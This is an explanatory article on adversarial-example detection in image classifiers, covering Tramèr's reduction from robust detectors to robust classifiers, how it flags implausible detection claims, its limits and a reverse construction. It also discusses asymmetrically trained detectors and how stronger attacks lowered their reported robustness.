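The noise test passes the check with either year's figures, even though Tramèr and colleagues had already cut its detection rate to zero. Passing only means the claimed detection rate isn't implausibly high.

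A detector that Raghuram and colleagues published in 2021 failed this check even though its developers had tested it with adaptive attacks. On CIFAR-10, attacks could change an image by up to 4.0 in $L_2$ distance. The clean error was 5 percent, the detector missed 19 percent of attacks, and its false positive rate was 20 percent. Those figures imply a classifier with at least 56 percent accuracy against changes of up to 2.0, but the best classifier reached only 10 percent. On handwritten digits, the limit was 8.9, which is more than the average distance from one digit to the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker could often swap in another clean image.

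Most of the other tests used fixed attacks, and Tramèr treated their results as estimates of the worst case. The detection rates may be accurate for those attacks, but they are implausible as claims of robustness against every attack of the same size.

Accuracy against large changes may also have a ceiling. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted formulas that predict robustness from network size and the amount and quality of training data. These formulas predict that accuracy at 8/255 will level off near 90 percent. In a small study, people also labelled only about 90 percent of attacked images correctly, because some of the changes had made the original label inappropriate. A detector robust on more than 90 percent of images at 16/255 would therefore imply a classifier that is more accurate than people at 8/255.

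### What the result does not show

The classifier in the proof is too slow to run. If each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values can change by up to 4/255 in either direction, in steps of 1/255, there are up to $9^{3072}$ images to search, a number with more than 2,900 digits. A gradient search would be faster but could miss the points that the detector accepts. A fast, robust detector could therefore exist even if no fast classifier is equally robust.

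Tramèr doubts that this gap explains the published results, because nobody knows how to use unlimited computing time to make a classifier more robust. Robustness seems to be limited mainly by a lack of data, since adversarial training can reach 100 percent accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 training images but does much worse on new ones. The classifier in the proof also needs its extra computing time only when it labels an image, because its detector is trained in the ordinary way.

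This argument is reasonable, but it isn't a proof. Bartoldson and colleagues raised the record by 3 points using more computation, though they spent it on training and combined it with more data. Tramèr also cites artificial problems where learning a robust classifier is provably hard for any fast algorithm under standard cryptographic assumptions. The reduction doesn't rule out a fast robust detector for those problems.

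Limits that hold regardless of computing time do carry over. If no classifier for some task can be both accurate and robust at size $\epsilon$, no detector can be both at $2\epsilon$. (The paper prints $\epsilon/2$ here, but its theorem gives $2\epsilon$.)

The proof also requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality. The size of an adversarial patch, a sticker that covers part of an image, isn't such a distance, because two small patches in opposite corners don't fit inside one patch of twice the size. The result also doesn't apply to jailbreak prompts unless the detection claim limits how far a prompt may be from some original prompt.

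### How much a reject option can gain

The result also works in reverse. Given a classifier robust at $\epsilon/2$, Tramèr builds a detector robust at $\epsilon$ that rejects an input if any point within $\epsilon/2$ of it gets a different label. Suppose this detector accepted $\hat x$, within $\epsilon$ of $x$, with a wrong label. The classifier would then give that wrong label to every point within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$, including the midpoint between $\hat x$ and $x$. But the midpoint is also within $\epsilon/2$ of $x$, where the classifier is always right, so this cannot happen.

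So a reject option can double the size of change that a system withstands, but this construction produces false positives because it rejects every clean image that the classifier labels correctly but not robustly. Applied to the 2026 leader, it would give robustness at 16/255 while rejecting at least $93.68 - 73.71$, or about 20 percent, of clean images.

Results for certified defences, which come with a mathematical proof of robustness for each image, closely match the factor of two. In Tramèr's comparison, a certified CIFAR-10 classifier was robust on 39 percent of images at a perturbation size of 4/255, and a certified detector was robust on 37 percent at 8/255. At 8/255 for the classifier and 16/255 for the detector, the figures were 33 and 32 percent. This detector is fast enough to run, so benefiting from rejection doesn't always require a computationally infeasible search.

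### Detectors trained against attacks

Adversarial training can make a detector more robust, just as it does a classifier. Yin, Rohde and Kolouri (2019), in *Adversarial Example Detection and Classification with Asymmetrical Adversarial Training*, train a separate detector $h_k$ for each class $k$. It learns to accept clean images of its own class and to reject images of other classes, even after PGD has altered them to raise its score. The training minimises

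$$\mathbb{E}_{x \notin k}\Big[\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \leq \epsilon} L\big(h_k(x + \delta), 0\big)\Big] + \mathbb{E}_{x \in k}\Big[L\big(h_k(x), 1\big)\Big]$$

where 1 means "accept" and 0 means "reject". The method is asymmetrical because PGD alters only the images from other classes.

There are two ways to use these detectors. In the integrated version, an ordinary network predicts a class, then that class's detector accepts or rejects the image. The generative version uses only the detectors, predicting the class whose detector gives the highest score and rejecting the image if that score is too low.

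The individual detectors held up well in the original tests. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the AUCs for the first two classes were 0.922 and 0.953 against a 20-step attack, and 0.920 and 0.950 against one with 500 steps. With a threshold that accepted 95 percent of clean images, an attacker needed a mean $L_2$ change of 1.5 to get past the generative version, compared with 1.1 for the dropout detector. (The paper calls an accepted adversarial image a "false positive", the reverse of the usual meaning.)

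The attack on the whole system was weaker. For the generative version, it raised the highest score among the wrong classes. It could do this by raising every detector's score equally, which would leave the predicted class unchanged. With the better attack described earlier, Tramèr and colleagues cut robust accuracy from 30 to 11 percent for the integrated version and from 55 to 37 percent for the generative one.

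The remaining robustness may be real, since the detectors are simple and an attack with no limit on the size of the change produces recognisable pictures of the target class, as it does with other robust networks. But 37 percent is less than adversarial training achieves without a detector. RobustBench lists 44.04 percent for the network that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017.

The training objective may be responsible. It trains the detectors for the wrong classes to give attacked images low scores, but doesn't train the detector for the right class to give them high scores. Tramèr and colleagues suggest training every detector on every attacked image.

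The original claim of 55 percent at 8/255 would have passed the check, since it implies only 55 percent at 4/255. The check did flag another claim for these detectors, of at least 90 percent robust accuracy for $L_2$ changes of up to 1.7, because the best classifier reached only 66 percent at half that size. A much better detector is possible in principle. The reverse construction would turn the 2021 classifier with 79 percent accuracy at 4/255 into a system with 79 percent at 8/255, but this system would need an exhaustive search and would reject or mislabel 21 percent of clean images.
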